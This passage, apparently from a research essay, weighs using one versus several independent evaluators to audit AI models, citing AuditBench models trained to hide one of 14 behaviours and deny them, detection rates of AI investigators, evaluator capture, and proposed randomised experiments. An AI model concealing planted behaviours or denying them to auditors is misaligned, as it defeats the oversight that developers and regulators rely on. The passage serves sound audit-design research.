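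Using more evaluators also gives more people access to a company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out its size and design, and that evaluators who test safeguards learn how to get round them. They think leaks are unlikely and that companies can reduce the risk with monitored systems and confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues mention another way to protect secrets, which is to have different auditors examine different parts of a company. But then no two auditors check the same part, so this is a poor fit for the most serious claims, which need redundant checks.

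If an evaluator mainly lacks tools, giving it better ones would help more than adding a second evaluator. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the AI investigator found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58% with the best extra tool. Two chat-only investigators would also reach about 58%, but only if they failed independently, and some models were hard for every attempt. Deeper access does not always help more. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only its outputs.

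Extra time or computing power also stops helping at some point. In the exercise Seah and colleagues describe, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved results, unlike in the British test. More time also won't help if the first evaluator has found the fault and does not want to report it. A developer with one competent but rushed evaluator should usually give it more time before hiring another. If outsiders have reason to doubt that evaluator's independence, a second evaluator is a better use of the money.

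### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could compare arrangements of evaluators by testing them on models with planted faults. AuditBench already provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Researchers could randomly assign such models to one evaluator, to two who work separately, or to two who divide the work and review each other, and give each arrangement the same total time. They could also falsely tell some lone evaluators that a partner was checking the same model.

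Supporters of several evaluators would be right if pairs reported more of the faults than a single evaluator, and if people who expected a partner searched as hard as those who did not. If expecting a partner made people miss so many more faults that pairs did no better than one evaluator, critics would be right.

The experiment would need about 170 trials of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 83%. AI investigators could run that many trials cheaply (Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each tool), but they may not relax or give in to pressure as people do. To study capture, the researchers would also need human evaluators with something to lose, such as a follow-up contract that the client could withhold.

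After an evaluator had finished, a government institute could repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests without seeing the original results. The institutes have worked together before. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, though it found none published since.

One repeat of each test would not be enough. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, each model had mixed results on about half of the tasks in one set, solving them on some of its 10 attempts and failing on others. The institute would need to run each test several times with the original settings, then use its own methods to look for errors that both sets of runs might share.

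If the original results were consistently more reassuring than the repeats, especially near a threshold, that would suggest capture and support using a second evaluator. Errors in both directions would suggest carelessness or chance, which a second evaluator could also help to correct. If the results almost always matched, even with new methods, the second evaluator would add little.

To compare one evaluator with two on real models, a regulator could choose at random which claims get a second evaluator. Without random selection, the comparison would mislead, because developers might bring in a second evaluator for the riskiest models. Researchers would then count the serious faults that evaluators reported before release and those that emerged afterwards.

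The results would favour using two evaluators if more faults were reported before release and fewer afterwards. Critics would have the better case if just as many faults emerged after release and first evaluators ran fewer tests when they had a partner. Frontier releases are few and serious faults are rare, so the regulator would probably have to combine several developers' results over several years.
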